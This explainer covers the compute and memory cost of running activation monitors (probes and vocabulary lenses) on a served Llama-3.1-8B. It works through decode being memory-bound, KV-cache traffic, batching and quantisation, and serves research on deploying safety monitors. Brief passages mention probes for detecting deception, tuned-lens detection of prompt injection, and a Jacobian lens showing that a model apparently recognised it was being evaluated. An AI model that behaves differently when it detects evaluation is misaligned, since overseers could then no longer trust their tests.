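# How memory-bound decoding changes the cost of activation monitors

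## What is an activation monitor, and what happens when a model generates a token?

An activation monitor is a small classifier or readout that runs on a language model's activations while the model serves users. Activations are the intermediate vectors that the model computes as it turns input text into the next word of its reply. They can contain information that is missing from the reply. Developers use activation monitors to catch people seeking help with cyberattacks or weapons, and researchers use them to look for signs of deception.

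A second language model can also screen traffic by reading each conversation as text. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that this could double the cost of serving if the second model is about as capable as the first. An activation monitor costs far less because the model has to compute its activations anyway, so only the monitor's own calculation is extra. But the amount of arithmetic in that calculation is a poor guide to the time it adds, because of how a server produces text.

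### One request, from prompt to reply

The example throughout is Llama-3.1-8B, an open-weight model from Meta, running on a single Nvidia H100 GPU. It has about 8 billion weights (learned numbers), stored in bf16, a format that takes two bytes per number. The model is a transformer, a stack of layers that each combine an attention block, which brings in information from earlier in the text, with a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. It has 32 layers and a width d of 4,096.

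Suppose a user sends a prompt of 1,000 tokens, each a word or part of a word. The model looks up a vector of 4,096 numbers for each token and passes it through the layers. Each layer computes an update F(h) from the token's current vector h and, through attention, from earlier tokens, then replaces h with h + F(h). This running sum is called the residual stream. Most monitors read it, and *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), a paper on a software library for running probes on live servers, calls it the standard site for probing.

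After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix W_U. This matrix has one row for each of the 128,256 tokens in the vocabulary, so the product contains one score per token. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities, which the server uses to pick the next token.

All 1,000 prompt tokens are available at the start, so the GPU can process them in parallel, in a few large matrix multiplications per layer. This phase is called prefill, and it ends with the first token of the reply. Each later token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to generate the rest one at a time, in a phase called decode. Each decode step is one forward pass, which takes in the token just generated and produces the next one. A reply of 200 tokens takes one prefill and 199 decode steps.

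Attention needs two vectors, a key and a value, for every earlier token at every layer. Recomputing them at each step would be very wasteful, so the server stores them in the KV cache. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, give its size for one request as

2 × layers × key-value heads × head width × tokens × 2 bytes,

where the first 2 counts keys and values and the last is the size of a 16-bit number. Llama-3.1-8B has 8 key-value heads of width 128, which makes 131,072 bytes per token. The 1,000-token prompt therefore leaves behind 131 MB, and a context of 4,096 tokens takes 537 MB, against 16 GB for the weights. The cache would be four times larger if each of the model's 32 attention heads had its own keys and values. In this design four heads share each set, which Meta chose, according to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), to speed up inference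 and shrink the cache.

### Why servers run requests in batches

To produce one token for one user, the GPU has to read about 15 GB of weights from its main memory (all of them except the lookup table for input tokens, from which it needs only one row). It uses each weight once, then reads them all again for the next token. Patel and Singh point out that this leaves the arithmetic units idle most of the time. Servers therefore run many requests in a batch, so that one read of the weights serves all of them. However, each request has its own KV cache, which the GPU must read separately.

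Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang batch requests, schedule token generation, manage cache memory and call optimised GPU programs (Yu, Xiong and colleagues, 2026, *Enabling Performant and Flexible Model-Internal Observability for LLM Inference*). In decode, every active request contributes one token per step (*CoRun*, 2026), so the batch can never be larger than the number of requests the server admits at once.

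In practice the engines use continuous batching, in which requests join and leave between steps. A single forward pass can contain decode tokens from some requests and chunks of a long prompt from another. Khatri describes the batch inside a layer as one tensor of shape [T, d], whose T rows belong to whichever requests the scheduler picked for that step. With 32 requests in decode and no prompts in progress, T is 32. A monitor can score all 32 rows in one matrix multiplication, but the rows must then be matched to users, and the mapping can change at every step.

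Three measures describe how fast a server is:

- **TTFT**, time to first token, runs from the arrival of a request to the first token of the reply. It covers any wait in the queue, and prefill.
- **TPOT**, time per output token, is the average gap between tokens after that.
- **Throughput** is the number of tokens per second that the server produces for all users together.

If a decode step takes 10 milliseconds and the batch holds 32 requests, TPOT is 10 milliseconds, each user receives 100 tokens per second, and throughput is 3,200 tokens per second. A bigger batch usually raises throughput but also increases TPOT. A monitor that runs on generated tokens affects TPOT, while one that runs on the prompt affects TTFT.

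### What the monitors compute

A linear probe is the simplest monitor. It takes the activation h at one layer and computes

score = w·h + b,

where w is a learned vector of the same width as h and b is a learned constant. A sigmoid turns the score into a probability, and the operator sets a threshold. Tillman and Mossing (2025), in *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, describe some version of this as the baseline approach: collect labelled examples, then train a logistic regression on one layer's activations.

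That gives one score per token, but the operator usually wants a verdict on a whole prompt or reply. Averaging the scores works badly on long inputs, because a short harmful passage barely changes an average over thousands of harmless tokens. In *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues instead used the highest value reached by an exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score and half the previous average. This requires storing only a couple of extra numbers per request.

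An MLP probe replaces the linear probe's single vector with a small neural network. With one hidden layer, it computes v·ReLU(A h), where A is a learned matrix with one row per hidden unit, ReLU sets negative values to zero, and v is a learned vector. It can detect patterns that no single direction in the activation captures. Both kinds of probe are trained to detect something chosen in advance. Kramár and colleagues trained probes to recognise requests for help with cyberattacks, and their findings informed the probes that Google DeepMind now runs in user-facing versions of Gemini. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B to recognise "high-stakes" conversations, where a wrong answer could do real harm.

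A lens is more open-ended. It turns an intermediate activation into scores over the vocabulary, and a person or program can then inspect the highest-scoring tokens. The three lenses relevant here differ only in what they do to h before the unembedding.

The logit lens leaves h unchanged and treats it as the output of the last layer, computing W_U norm(h), where norm is the model's own final normalisation. Researchers use it to watch a prediction take shape from layer to layer. It works reasonably well on GPT-2, but Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found it unreliable on several other models. In more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, its top prediction was often the input token. One reason is that different layers may represent the same feature differently, while W_U fits only the last layer.

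Belrose and colleagues' tuned lens corrects for this with a learned matrix A and offset b for each layer, and computes W_U norm(A h + b). They trained A and b to make the result match the model's final prediction as closely as possible. The tuned lens gives a clearer picture of intermediate predictions. They also used it to detect prompt injection (instructions hidden in a model's input to hijack the model), often with near-perfect accuracy.

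The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic researchers introduced in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, computes W_U norm(J h). Each layer has its own d-by-d matrix J, which holds the average effect of a small change in h on the final residual stream at the same position and at later ones. The arithmetic is almost the same as for the tuned lens, but the tuned lens approximates the next-token prediction, whereas the Jacobian lens picks out words that the activation makes the model more likely to produce now or later. The Anthropic researchers used it for safety audits, and in some tests the readouts included words such as "fake" and "fictional" when the model had apparently recognised that it was being evaluated. The readouts are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and the basic version handles only concepts that fit in one token. The *jspace-lenses*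 files contain a fitted Jacobian lens for the instruction-tuned version of the running example, with one 4,096-by-4,096 matrix for each of its 32 layers.

An operator who wants to watch for a few hundred concepts doesn't need all 128,256 scores. A concept dictionary keeps only the rows of W_U for the tokens of interest. With the Jacobian lens, the operator can also multiply those rows by J once, in advance, and store the result. Each concept then has a fixed vector of width d, and reading it takes one dot product with h. A dictionary of 1,000 concepts therefore takes the same resources to run as 1,000 linear probes on the same layer.

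In Llama, the normalisation divides J h by its overall size. The shortcut skips this division, though the learned scaling of each coordinate can be built into the stored vectors beforehand. The ranking of concepts for a given token stays the same, but scores from different tokens are no longer on the same scale, so thresholds need calibrating on the raw scores. A softmax over the dictionary alone doesn't solve this, because its outputs always add up to one. With a list of violent words, some concept would come out on top even in a conversation about the weather.

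The table gives the arithmetic for one token at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. A matrix multiplication takes two floating-point operations (FLOPs) per matrix entry, one multiplication and one addition. The model multiplies each token's vector by about 7.5 billion weights, so the model itself uses about 15 billion FLOPs per token, not counting attention over the cached tokens, which grows with context length. The MLP probe's hidden width is an arbitrary example.

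| Monitor | Main computation | FLOPs per token | Share of the model's own |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | w·h + b | 8,192 | 0.00005% |
| MLP probe, 512 hidden units | v·ReLU(A h) | 4.2 million | 0.03% |
| Concept dictionary, 1,000 concepts | 1,000 stored vectors times h | 8.2 million | 0.05% |
| Logit lens, full vocabulary | W_U norm(h) | 1.05 billion | 7.0% |
| Tuned lens, full vocabulary | W_U norm(A h + b) | 1.08 billion | 7.2% |
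| Jacobian lens, full vocabulary | W_U norm(J h) | 1.08 billion | 7.2% |

Nearly all the computation in the lenses comes from multiplying by W_U, which maps to the vocabulary and takes about a billion FLOPs. Multiplying by J adds only about 34 million.

### Why monitor every token

A harmless-looking prompt can lead to a harmful reply, and the harmful part may come late. An operator who streams replies to users wants to detect that part as the model writes it. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) built the linear probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* for this setting, and it makes a prediction at each token of the reply. A probe's score can be ready while the model is still sampling the next token, whereas a separate classifier needs at least one forward pass of its own. If the score is too high, the server can cut the reply off. Khatri notes that in vLLM the stop takes effect at the next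 scheduling step at the earliest, so the model will probably generate at least one more token.

The other reason is that probes need little compute. McKenzie and colleagues estimate that their probes use about a million times fewer FLOPs than comparable language-model monitors, not counting the compute that produces the activations, and argue that this makes it feasible to check every interaction. Their probes were weaker when false alarms had to be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, they caught about 43% of high-stakes cases, while a prompted Llama-70B caught about 55%. Probes are therefore better suited to filtering cases than to making the final decision. Researchers at both Google DeepMind and Anthropic use them in a cascade, where a monitor that needs little compute checks everything and a larger one checks only the cases the first one flags. Because the first monitor has to run all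 the time, even a small delay per token matters.

In the table, a linear probe adds almost no arithmetic, while a full-vocabulary lens adds much more. Reading the Jacobian lens at five layers, for instance, adds 36% to the model's arithmetic but can lengthen a decode step by much less, because memory traffic, not arithmetic, limits decoding speed at ordinary batch sizes.

A probe that does less than a millionth of the model's arithmetic can still nearly triple the time per output token (TPOT), depending on how the server reads the activations. *ProbeX*, an open-source project that runs a linear safety probe on live servers, includes measurements on Llama-3.1-8B with one request at a time. When the server read the activations through a standard PyTorch hook (code attached to a point in the model), TPOT rose by 194% on vLLM and by 76% on SGLang. The hook had forced the engine to switch off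 CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of GPU operations that the server can replay without issuing each one separately. When the server read the same activations with CUDA graphs left on, the increase was about 0%.

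## Why is decoding limited by memory traffic, and when does it stop being so?

To multiply by a matrix, a GPU has to read the matrix from its main memory, HBM (high-bandwidth memory), and then do the arithmetic. It can compute with one piece while loading the next, so the slower of the two jobs determines how long the multiplication takes. Decoding is usually memory-bound, which means that moving the data takes longer than computing with it. A larger batch increases the arithmetic done for each weight the GPU reads, but every request also adds its own KV cache to read. At ordinary context lengths, reading those caches keeps decoding memory-bound even with large batches.

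### The roofline and the ridge point

An H100 can perform at most 989 trillion floating-point operations per second (989 TFLOP/s) in bf16, and it can read at most 3.35 trillion bytes per second (3.35 TB/s) from HBM. How much of that arithmetic an operation can use depends on its arithmetic intensity, the number of floating-point operations it performs per byte it moves from HBM. The roofline model puts an upper bound on speed:

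attainable FLOP/s = the smaller of (peak FLOP/s) and (bandwidth × arithmetic intensity).

On a graph of speed against intensity, this bound is a slope that runs into a flat ceiling. The corner where they meet is the ridge point. Zadouri, Strauss and Dao (2025), in *Hardware-Efficient Attention for Fast Decoding*, calculate it for the H100:

989 TFLOP/s ÷ 3.35 TB/s ≈ 295 FLOP per byte.

An operation is memory-bound if its intensity is below the ridge point and compute-bound if it is above. At an intensity of 1 FLOP per byte, an operation can reach at most 3.35 TFLOP/s, about a third of one percent of the chip's peak.

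### Weights share their reads, KV caches don't

Take a weight matrix with n entries. In bf16 it occupies 2n bytes, which the GPU reads once per decode step. Each request in the batch contributes one token, and multiplying one token's vector by the matrix takes 2n operations. With b requests, the intensity is therefore

2nb ÷ 2n = b FLOP per byte.

If we ignore the traffic for the tokens' own vectors, which are small next to the weight matrix, one request gives an intensity of 1 and 32 requests give 32. The weight multiplies become compute-bound at about 295 requests. In prefill, all the tokens of a prompt share each read of the weights, so a single prompt of 1,000 tokens has an intensity near 1,000 and is compute-bound.

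Batching does not raise the intensity of attention, however. Suppose a request has s tokens in its KV cache and each attention head has width d_h. The head compares the new token's query vector with s keys, which takes 2·s·d_h operations, and then adds up the s values, weighted by the results, which takes another 2·s·d_h. The keys and values together contain 2·s·d_h numbers, or 4·s·d_h bytes in bf16, so the GPU performs one operation per byte, an intensity of 1. A second request of the same length has its own cache, so it doubles both the operations and the bytes, and the intensity stays at 1 for any batch size.

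The ratio is higher in Llama-3.1-8B because it uses grouped-query attention, in which four heads share each set of keys and values. Each byte is used in four times as many operations, so the intensity is about 4. Zadouri and colleagues find that the intensity generally roughly equals the number of heads that share a set. An intensity of 4 is still about 74 times lower than the ridge point.

### How long a decode step takes

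Within each layer the model alternates between weight multiplies and attention, and each needs the result of the one before. A reasonable estimate of the time for a step therefore adds the two:

step time = the larger of (weight bytes ÷ bandwidth) and (weight FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP/s) + (KV cache bytes ÷ bandwidth).

The formula omits the arithmetic in attention. At 4 FLOP per byte, this arithmetic takes little more than 1% of the time needed to read the cache, and the GPU does it during the read.

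In the running example, reading the weights, about 15 GB, takes 4.5 ms, while the arithmetic on them takes 0.015 ms per request. The 537 MB cache of a request with 4,096 tokens takes 0.16 ms to read. With 32 such requests, the caches total 17 GB and take 5.1 ms to read, slightly longer than the weights. The whole step takes 9.6 ms.

| Requests, 4,096 tokens each | Weight read | Weight arithmetic | KV cache read | Step time | Tokens per second, all users |
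| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.5 ms | 0.02 ms | 0.2 ms | 4.6 ms | 215 |
| 8 | 4.5 ms | 0.1 ms | 1.3 ms | 5.8 ms | 1,390 |
| 32 | 4.5 ms | 0.5 ms | 5.1 ms | 9.6 ms | 3,330 |
| 64 | 4.5 ms | 1.0 ms | 10.3 ms | 14.7 ms | 4,340 |
| 119 | 4.5 ms | 1.8 ms | 19.1 ms | 23.6 ms | 5,050 |

The table stops at 119 requests because that many fill the GPU's memory. An H100 has 80 GB, and the model takes up 16 GB of it. *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (Singh, 2026) calculates that the remaining 64 GB can hold 488,000 tokens of cache, or 119 requests of 4,096 tokens. Real servers fit fewer, because they also need memory for activations. With vLLM's default limit of 90% of the GPU's memory, about 104 requests fit. Either way, the server runs out of memory well before the 295 requests at which the weight multiplies would become compute-bound.

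Adding requests to a batch helps most when the batch is small. Going from one request to eight raises throughput more than sixfold and lengthens the step by only a quarter. An increase from 32 to 119 raises throughput by about half, but each user waits two and a half times as long for every token. With 119 requests, the chip spends most of the step reading caches, and adding requests doesn't make those reads more efficient. Even at that batch size, it reaches only about 9% of its peak arithmetic speed.

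These times are minimums because they assume that the GPU always reads at full bandwidth. Chen (2026), in *Memory-Bound but Not Bandwidth-Limited*, timed Llama-3.1-8B on an H100 in ordinary PyTorch, with one request and 4,096 tokens of context. The model ran at 31% of the speed possible at full bandwidth, or about 16 ms per step instead of 5, partly because the CPU was slow to issue work to the GPU. On an L4, a cheaper GPU with less than a tenth of the bandwidth, the same test reached 67% of that GPU's full-bandwidth speed.

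Optimised servers do better. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), a paper on letting models choose which parts of a long context to read, cites 55–66% of peak bandwidth and 33–40% of peak arithmetic throughput as the best reported figures for decoding. Its own estimates assume 70% and 40%. Because arithmetic then falls further short of its peak than bandwidth does, the weight multiplies become compute-bound at about 170 requests instead of 295. Even 170 requests is more than the running example can hold at 4,096 tokens each.

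### Why a bigger batch isn't enough

Shorter contexts would let more requests fit. At about 1,650 tokens each, the GPU has room for 295 requests, enough for the weight multiplies to reach the ridge point. The step as a whole is still limited by memory traffic, because the caches fill the same 64 GB and take 19 ms to read, while the weights account for only 4.5 ms.

In the formula, each request beyond 295 adds 15 microseconds of weight arithmetic, plus 0.039 microseconds of cache reading for every token of its context. These times are equal at about 390 tokens. Arithmetic therefore takes up most of the step only when the server handles more than 295 requests at once and their contexts average under 390 tokens, roughly 300 words including the system prompt and the reply so far. With the more realistic utilisation figures, the context limit is about 680 tokens.

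Singh reaches the same conclusion from the intensity of the whole step, which is all its operations divided by all its bytes. Adding requests raises the intensity towards a ceiling that depends on the context length. For Llama-3-70B at 128,000 tokens, the ceiling is 11.3 FLOP per byte. For the running example, Singh's formula gives 17 FLOP per byte with 32 requests of 4,096 tokens, and a ceiling of about 32 at that context length. Both are well below the ridge point of 295.

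The figures so far are calculated from specifications. *Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2025) reports measurements on a real GPU. The experiments ran four models in vLLM on one H100, with prompts of 161 tokens and replies of 338, and increased the batch size until the caches filled the memory. Throughput stopped growing in proportion to batch size long before that. OPT-2.7B produced 225 tokens per second with one request and 7,607 with 256, so throughput rose 34 times while the number of requests rose 256 times.

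Earlier researchers had often explained such plateaus by saying that the GPU had run out of arithmetic. Recasens and colleagues profiled the individual GPU programs and found that it had run out of memory bandwidth, specifically during attention. They measured the following in decode, at the largest batch for each model:

| Model | Largest batch | Read bandwidth in use, average | Compute warps in flight, average | Memory traffic during attention |
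| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OPT-1.3B | 512 | 48% | 13% | 1.51 TB/s |
| OPT-2.7B | 256 | 61% | 31% | 1.56 TB/s |
| Llama-2-7B | 128 | 71% | 10% | 1.53 TB/s |
| Llama-2-13B | 80 | 77% | 10% | 1.51 TB/s |

Warps are the groups of threads that a GPU schedules together, so a low share in flight means that much of the chip is idle. The limit for the last column is 1.63 TB/s on this GPU. Attention used 93–96% of the available bandwidth and spent more than half of its cycles waiting for data. Its intensity was between 0.5 and 1 and hardly changed between a batch of one and the largest batch, as the derivation predicts. In OPT-1.3B, attention grew from about 5% of the step to more than 40%, while the weight multiplies shrank from about half to under 10%. The average bandwidth in the table is lower because only attention saturates the memory and the GPU sits idle while the CPU prepares the next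 step.

The percentages don't carry over directly to the running example, because this H100 was a 64 GB version with about half the bandwidth of the standard one, and none of the four models uses grouped-query attention. Llama-2-7B stores four times as much cache per token as Llama-3.1-8B, so its cache traffic at 500 tokens matches the running example's at 2,000. The slower memory may also explain why the weight multiplies stayed memory-bound even with 512 requests. If the chip has the standard H100's arithmetic speed, its ridge point is about 600, compared with 295 for the standard version.

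Singh (2026) estimates the context length at which cache traffic equals weight traffic. For Llama-3-8B, it is 122,500 tokens with one request, 3,800 with 32, and 957 with 128. These figures count all 16 GB of weights, and leaving out the input lookup table lowers them by about 7%. In *HiKV*, Fang, Yin and colleagues (2026) used a modelling tool to estimate the cache's share of traffic for the same model at long context, which was about 20% with one request and over 90% with 64. The formula above would give both percentages for contexts of around 30,000 tokens.

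At the other extreme, *Coverage-Verified Sparse Attention* (2026) includes measurements with one request and 8,000 tokens of context, where the cache makes up at most 7% of the traffic. Its method reads only about 12% of the cache, but decoding sped up by just 9–12%. Nearly all the traffic was weights, which the method does not reduce.

*NanoFlow* (2024), a paper on a serving system, concludes that modern language models run in a compute-bound regime, which only partly conflicts with *Mind the Memory Gap*. *NanoFlow* also classes the operations that read the KV cache as memory-bound, and its conclusion concerns serving as a whole, including prefill. A server that mixes chunks of prompts into its decode steps can easily have compute-bound weight multiplies. If 32 requests are decoding and the engine adds 512 prompt tokens to the same pass, each weight is used for 544 tokens, well past the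 ridge point. However, large services often run prefill and decode on separate GPUs, and a GPU that only decodes has no prompt tokens to add.

### Compressed caches

Some newer models have much smaller caches, or read much less of them, which eases the memory limit more than extra requests do. Multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced, stores one compressed vector per token in each layer, and all the heads use it as both key and value. Zadouri and colleagues show that its arithmetic intensity is about twice the number of query heads. DeepSeek's large models have 128 query heads, which puts attention close to the ridge point.

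Sources disagree about whether latent attention is compute-bound during decoding. *AMLA* (2025) describes it as typically compute-bound, while *GQLA* (2026) calculates an intensity of 242, just below the ridge point of the H800, a close relative of the H100. *AMLA*'s formula gives the same 242 for these dimensions, so the answer depends on the chip. It also depends on how many tokens the model processes per request in each step. With two, as in some forms of speculative decoding, the intensity doubles to 484 and attention is clearly compute-bound on these GPUs.

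Part of the rise in intensity comes from performing more operations. *NVFP4-MLA* (2026) compares DeepSeek's latent attention with grouped-query attention that uses eight sets of keys and values, with 128 query heads in both. Latent attention reads 3.6 times less data and performs 4.25 times as many operations, which together raise the intensity about 15-fold.

Other models keep the cache but read little of it. In GLM-5.3-Flash, a small component called an indexer scans a compressed summary of the context, and attention then reads the 2,048 tokens that score highest. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* reports that the part of the read that grows with context is 352 bytes per token, compared with 131,072 in the running example. The paper estimates that at 128,000 tokens this part takes 14% of a decode step in GLM-5.3-Flash and 20% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but 90% in Gemma-4-31B, which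 still reads the full context in ten of its layers. At a million tokens, it takes 56% in GLM-5.3-Flash and 67% in DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These are roofline estimates for a newer GPU, the B200, with a batch large enough to make the weight multiplies compute-bound. With such a batch, at 128,000 tokens, arithmetic takes about three quarters of the step in DeepSeek-V4-Pro but only about a third in GLM-5.3-Flash, because fixed-size reads, such as the 2,048 selected tokens, take half the step there. With only a few requests, reading the weights would make both models memory-bound.

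### Quantisation

Quantisation stores numbers in fewer bits, so the GPU has fewer bytes to read. Operators can apply it to the weights, the KV cache or both. Tiwari, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *QuantSpec*, conclude that quantising the weights helps more at short contexts and quantising the cache helps more at long ones. Batch size matters in the same way, since it also determines how much of the traffic is cache. For the running example at 4,096 tokens per request, the formula gives these step times, leaving out the small scale factors that quantised formats store alongside the numbers:

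| Storage | 1 request | 32 requests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| bf16 throughout | 4.6 ms | 9.6 ms |
| 4-bit weights | 1.3 ms | 6.2 ms |
| 4-bit KV cache | 4.5 ms | 5.8 ms |
| Both in 4 bits | 1.2 ms | 2.4 ms |

Quantising the weights can also make the weight multiplies compute-bound with fewer requests. If the GPU reads 4-bit weights and expands them to bf16 on the chip before multiplying, it performs four operations per byte for each request instead of one. The multiplies then become compute-bound at about 74 requests, fewer than the memory can hold. If the GPU both stores the weights and does the arithmetic in 8 bits, the threshold stays near 295 requests, because an H100 does 8-bit arithmetic twice as fast as bf16, which doubles its ridge point along with the operations per byte.

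A 4-bit cache lets the server hold four times as many requests, about 476 at 4,096 tokens each. At that batch size the weight multiplies become compute-bound and take 7.2 ms per step. But the caches fill the memory again and still take 19 ms to read, so the step as a whole stays memory-bound. Admitting fewer requests wouldn't change that, because it would reduce the arithmetic along with the reading. Compression raises the context length at which arithmetic and cache reading take equal time, from about 390 tokens to about 1,550. With more than 295 requests and an average context below about 1,550 tokens, arithmetic takes up most of the step.

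The savings also depend on the GPU program that does the multiplying. Chen tested 4-bit versions of Qwen-2.5-7B on an L4, where the bf16 model took 62 ms per step. The popular library bitsandbytes still took 59 ms, because it expands the weights in a separate operation and then runs an ordinary 16-bit multiply. AutoAWQ with the Marlin kernels took 45 ms. ExLlamaV2, whose kernels are tuned for that generation of GPU, took 17 ms, a speedup of 3.6 times, which is close to the reduction in bytes.

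### Mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts model replaces the feed-forward block in each layer with several such blocks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Mixtral 8×7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token, so it processes each token with only 12.9 billion of its 46.7 billion weights.

With a single request, the GPUs read only the chosen experts, about 26 GB. With 32 requests, nearly every expert has at least one token to process, so the GPUs read almost all of the model's 93 GB. The arithmetic per token stays the same. Each expert processes eight tokens on average, so its intensity is 8, compared with 32 for an ordinary model. To give each expert 295 tokens, the server would need about 1,180 requests, and more if some experts receive far more tokens than others.

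All the experts also have to stay in memory, as Patel and Singh point out, which leaves less room for KV caches. Mixtral in bf16 doesn't fit on one H100. It stores as much cache per token as Llama-3.1-8B, so 32 requests of 4,096 tokens still come to 17 GB, but that is only about 16% of the traffic. At this batch size a mixture-of-experts model is memory-bound mainly because of its weights, and adding requests keeps helping at larger batch sizes than in the running example. An operator who spreads the model over many GPUs can gather a much larger batch for each expert, and may then reach the compute limit in the expert layers while attention remains memory-bound.

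## How much time does an extra matrix multiply add to a decode step?

Decoding is limited by memory bandwidth, and the GPU uses only a small part of its arithmetic capacity. A monitor can use the spare capacity without adding time only if it works on data the GPU is already reading. Most monitors have their own weights, which the GPU must also read from memory. With one request in the batch, a new matrix a tenth the size of the model makes the weight reads take about a tenth longer.

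### Extra arithmetic and extra weights

Speculative decoding shows that extra arithmetic can add very little time to a decode step. A small draft model predicts the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one forward pass. For Llama-3.1-8B with one request, processing five tokens instead of one takes less than 0.1 ms of arithmetic, which the GPU can do during the 4.5 ms it spends reading the weights. *SpecSearch* (2026), a paper on tuning such systems, estimates that the check takes about as long as an ordinary step when few requests are running. Once decoding is compute-bound, each token checked lengthens the step by the time its arithmetic takes.

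Mittal, Gubrani and Kakollu (2026), in *Lifecycle-Optimal Tokenization*, measured the same effect on the unembedding matrix, the one that matters most for lenses. They timed the multiplication by itself on an A100, an older Nvidia GPU. With a model width of 512 and a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, the matrix takes up 268 MB. Multiplying one activation by it took 203 µs, close to the 198 µs needed to read 268 MB at the bandwidth they had measured on that GPU. Multiplying 64 activations took about 251 µs, only about a quarter longer than multiplying one.

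This works because all 64 activations use the same weights, but in a mixture-of-experts model, activations often use different weights. *The economics of speculative decoding*, a blog post, analyzes DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which sends each token to 6 of 256 experts. In a small batch, an extra token usually needs experts that no other token is using, so it adds almost as much time to the expert layers as an ordinary token does.

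A monitor's matrix is like one of those extra experts. The model doesn't use it, so the GPU has to fetch it from HBM at every step. It can't stay in the chip's cache between steps because 15 GB of model weights pass through the cache each time.

*Weights That Stay* (Qiang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) studies a component with the same problem. Some draft models pick their tokens one after another and multiply by the same vocabulary-sized matrix each time. In one of them, the matrix takes up 127 MB, and the multiplication took 44.4 µs per step on an H100. Reading it at full bandwidth takes 38 µs, while the arithmetic would take 0.13 µs at peak speed. In the serving engine SGLang, the component accounted for up to 12% of the time in a round of speculative decoding with Qwen3-4B.

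Loading the matrix into the chip's registers and shared memory once and keeping it there for a series of draft tokens made the component up to 11.6 times faster and raised serving throughput by up to 12.3%. But even a smaller, 78 MB version of the matrix didn't fit in the H100's 65 MB of on-chip storage until its weights were quantized to 8 bits. A monitor can't occupy that storage between decode steps because the model's layers need it.

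### A formula for the cost

A program that runs on a GPU is called a kernel. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Performance Background User's Guide*, the rule that the slower of reading and computing sets the time holds only for kernels with enough work to fill the chip. In very small kernels, fixed delays account for most of the time. A simple estimate for a monitor is therefore

added time = launch time + the larger of (bytes read ÷ bandwidth) and (FLOPs ÷ peak FLOP/s).

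If the monitor uses several kernels, the formula applies to each, and the times add up.

*Look Ma, No Bubbles!* (Spector, Juravsky et al., 2025) reports a measured launch time of about 2.1 µs per kernel on an H100, or 1.3 µs with CUDA graphs. The full delay around a kernel is longer because it also includes waiting for the slowest part of the previous kernel and for the first data to arrive. The paper uses 5 µs per kernel as an optimistic figure for the full delay.

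The rest of the formula depends on the size of the matrix and on how many activations share one read of it. When fewer than about 295 activations share a read, the read takes longer than the arithmetic, as with the model's own weights, so the time depends only on the size of the matrix.

The table applies this to the running example with one request, leaving out launch times. Its times are calculated minimums, like the earlier step times. For comparison, a whole step with 4,096 tokens of context takes 4.6 ms, or 4,600 µs.

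| Monitor | Bytes read | FLOPs | Read time | Arithmetic time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Linear probe | 8 KB | 8,192 | 0.002 µs | under 0.001 µs |
| MLP probe, 512 hidden units | 4.2 MB | 4.2 million | 1.3 µs | 0.004 µs |
| One J matrix | 34 MB | 34 million | 10 µs | 0.03 µs |
| 1,000 concepts on each of five layers | 41 MB | 41 million | 12 µs | 0.04 µs |
| W_U, read once | 1.05 GB | 1.05 billion | 314 µs | 1.1 µs |
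| The model's own weights | 15.0 GB | 15.0 billion | 4,480 µs | 15 µs |

With one request, the number of bytes equals the number of FLOPs in every row, so a monitor accounts for the same fraction of the model's weight traffic as of its arithmetic, and roughly the same fraction of the step time.

A linear probe is the exception, because launching its kernel takes at least 500 times longer than reading its weights. If an operator puts one probe on each of the 32 layers and runs each as a separate kernel, the probes read 262 KB in total, which takes less than 0.1 µs. The launches take 42 µs at 1.3 µs each and 160 µs at 5 µs each, or between 1% and 3.5% of the step.

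The estimate for W_U agrees with a measurement on a similar GPU. *Average-Depth Variable Execution via Request-Local Token Routing* (2026) includes timings of a modified Llama-3.1-8B on an A800, which has about 2 TB/s of bandwidth. With 16 requests, the input lookup and the unembedding together took 0.57 ms per step. Reading W_U at 2 TB/s takes about 0.52 ms.

### Why idle arithmetic units don't hide the cost

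The formula adds the monitor's time to the step because kernels normally run in strict order. Spector and colleagues explain that no part of a kernel can start until every part of the previous one has finished. Most of the arithmetic units are idle while attention reads the KV cache, but a monitor launched as its own kernel can't use them during that time.

Engineers can get around this by fusing kernels, so that the GPU does both jobs in one program, or by running two kernels side by side. Either method can hide the monitor's work only as far as the GPU has spare capacity for it. With one request, both the model and the monitor mostly need memory bandwidth. If the model already uses all of it, reading the monitor's data adds the same time whether it happens during the model's work or after it.

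Real servers leave some bandwidth unused. Cohere's *Inside the megakernel serving engine for North Mini Code* (2026) reports that vLLM, serving one request on an H100, ran North Mini Code at 39% of the speed full bandwidth would allow. Cohere fused the entire forward pass into one kernel and reached 62%. Part of the gain came from loading weights early. Weights don't depend on the text, so the GPU can fetch them while it is still computing the activation they will multiply.

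The same method would work for a monitor because its weights are also fixed. The GPU could load a J matrix or a concept dictionary during a gap in the model's own reads, and the monitor would then add less time than the formula predicts. However, a more efficient serving engine leaves fewer of these gaps.

### How much arithmetic a lens adds

The arithmetic of a lens is still worth calculating, since it determines the cost once many activations share each read. Let d be the model's width, V its vocabulary size and L its number of layers. Reading the full-vocabulary Jacobian lens at one layer takes 2d² operations for J and 2dV for W_U. A standard transformer layer has about 12d² weights, so the model uses about 24Ld² operations per token, not counting its own unembedding or attention over the cache. For a lens on K layers, the ratio is

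K(2d² + 2dV) ÷ 24Ld² = K(d + V) ÷ 12Ld.

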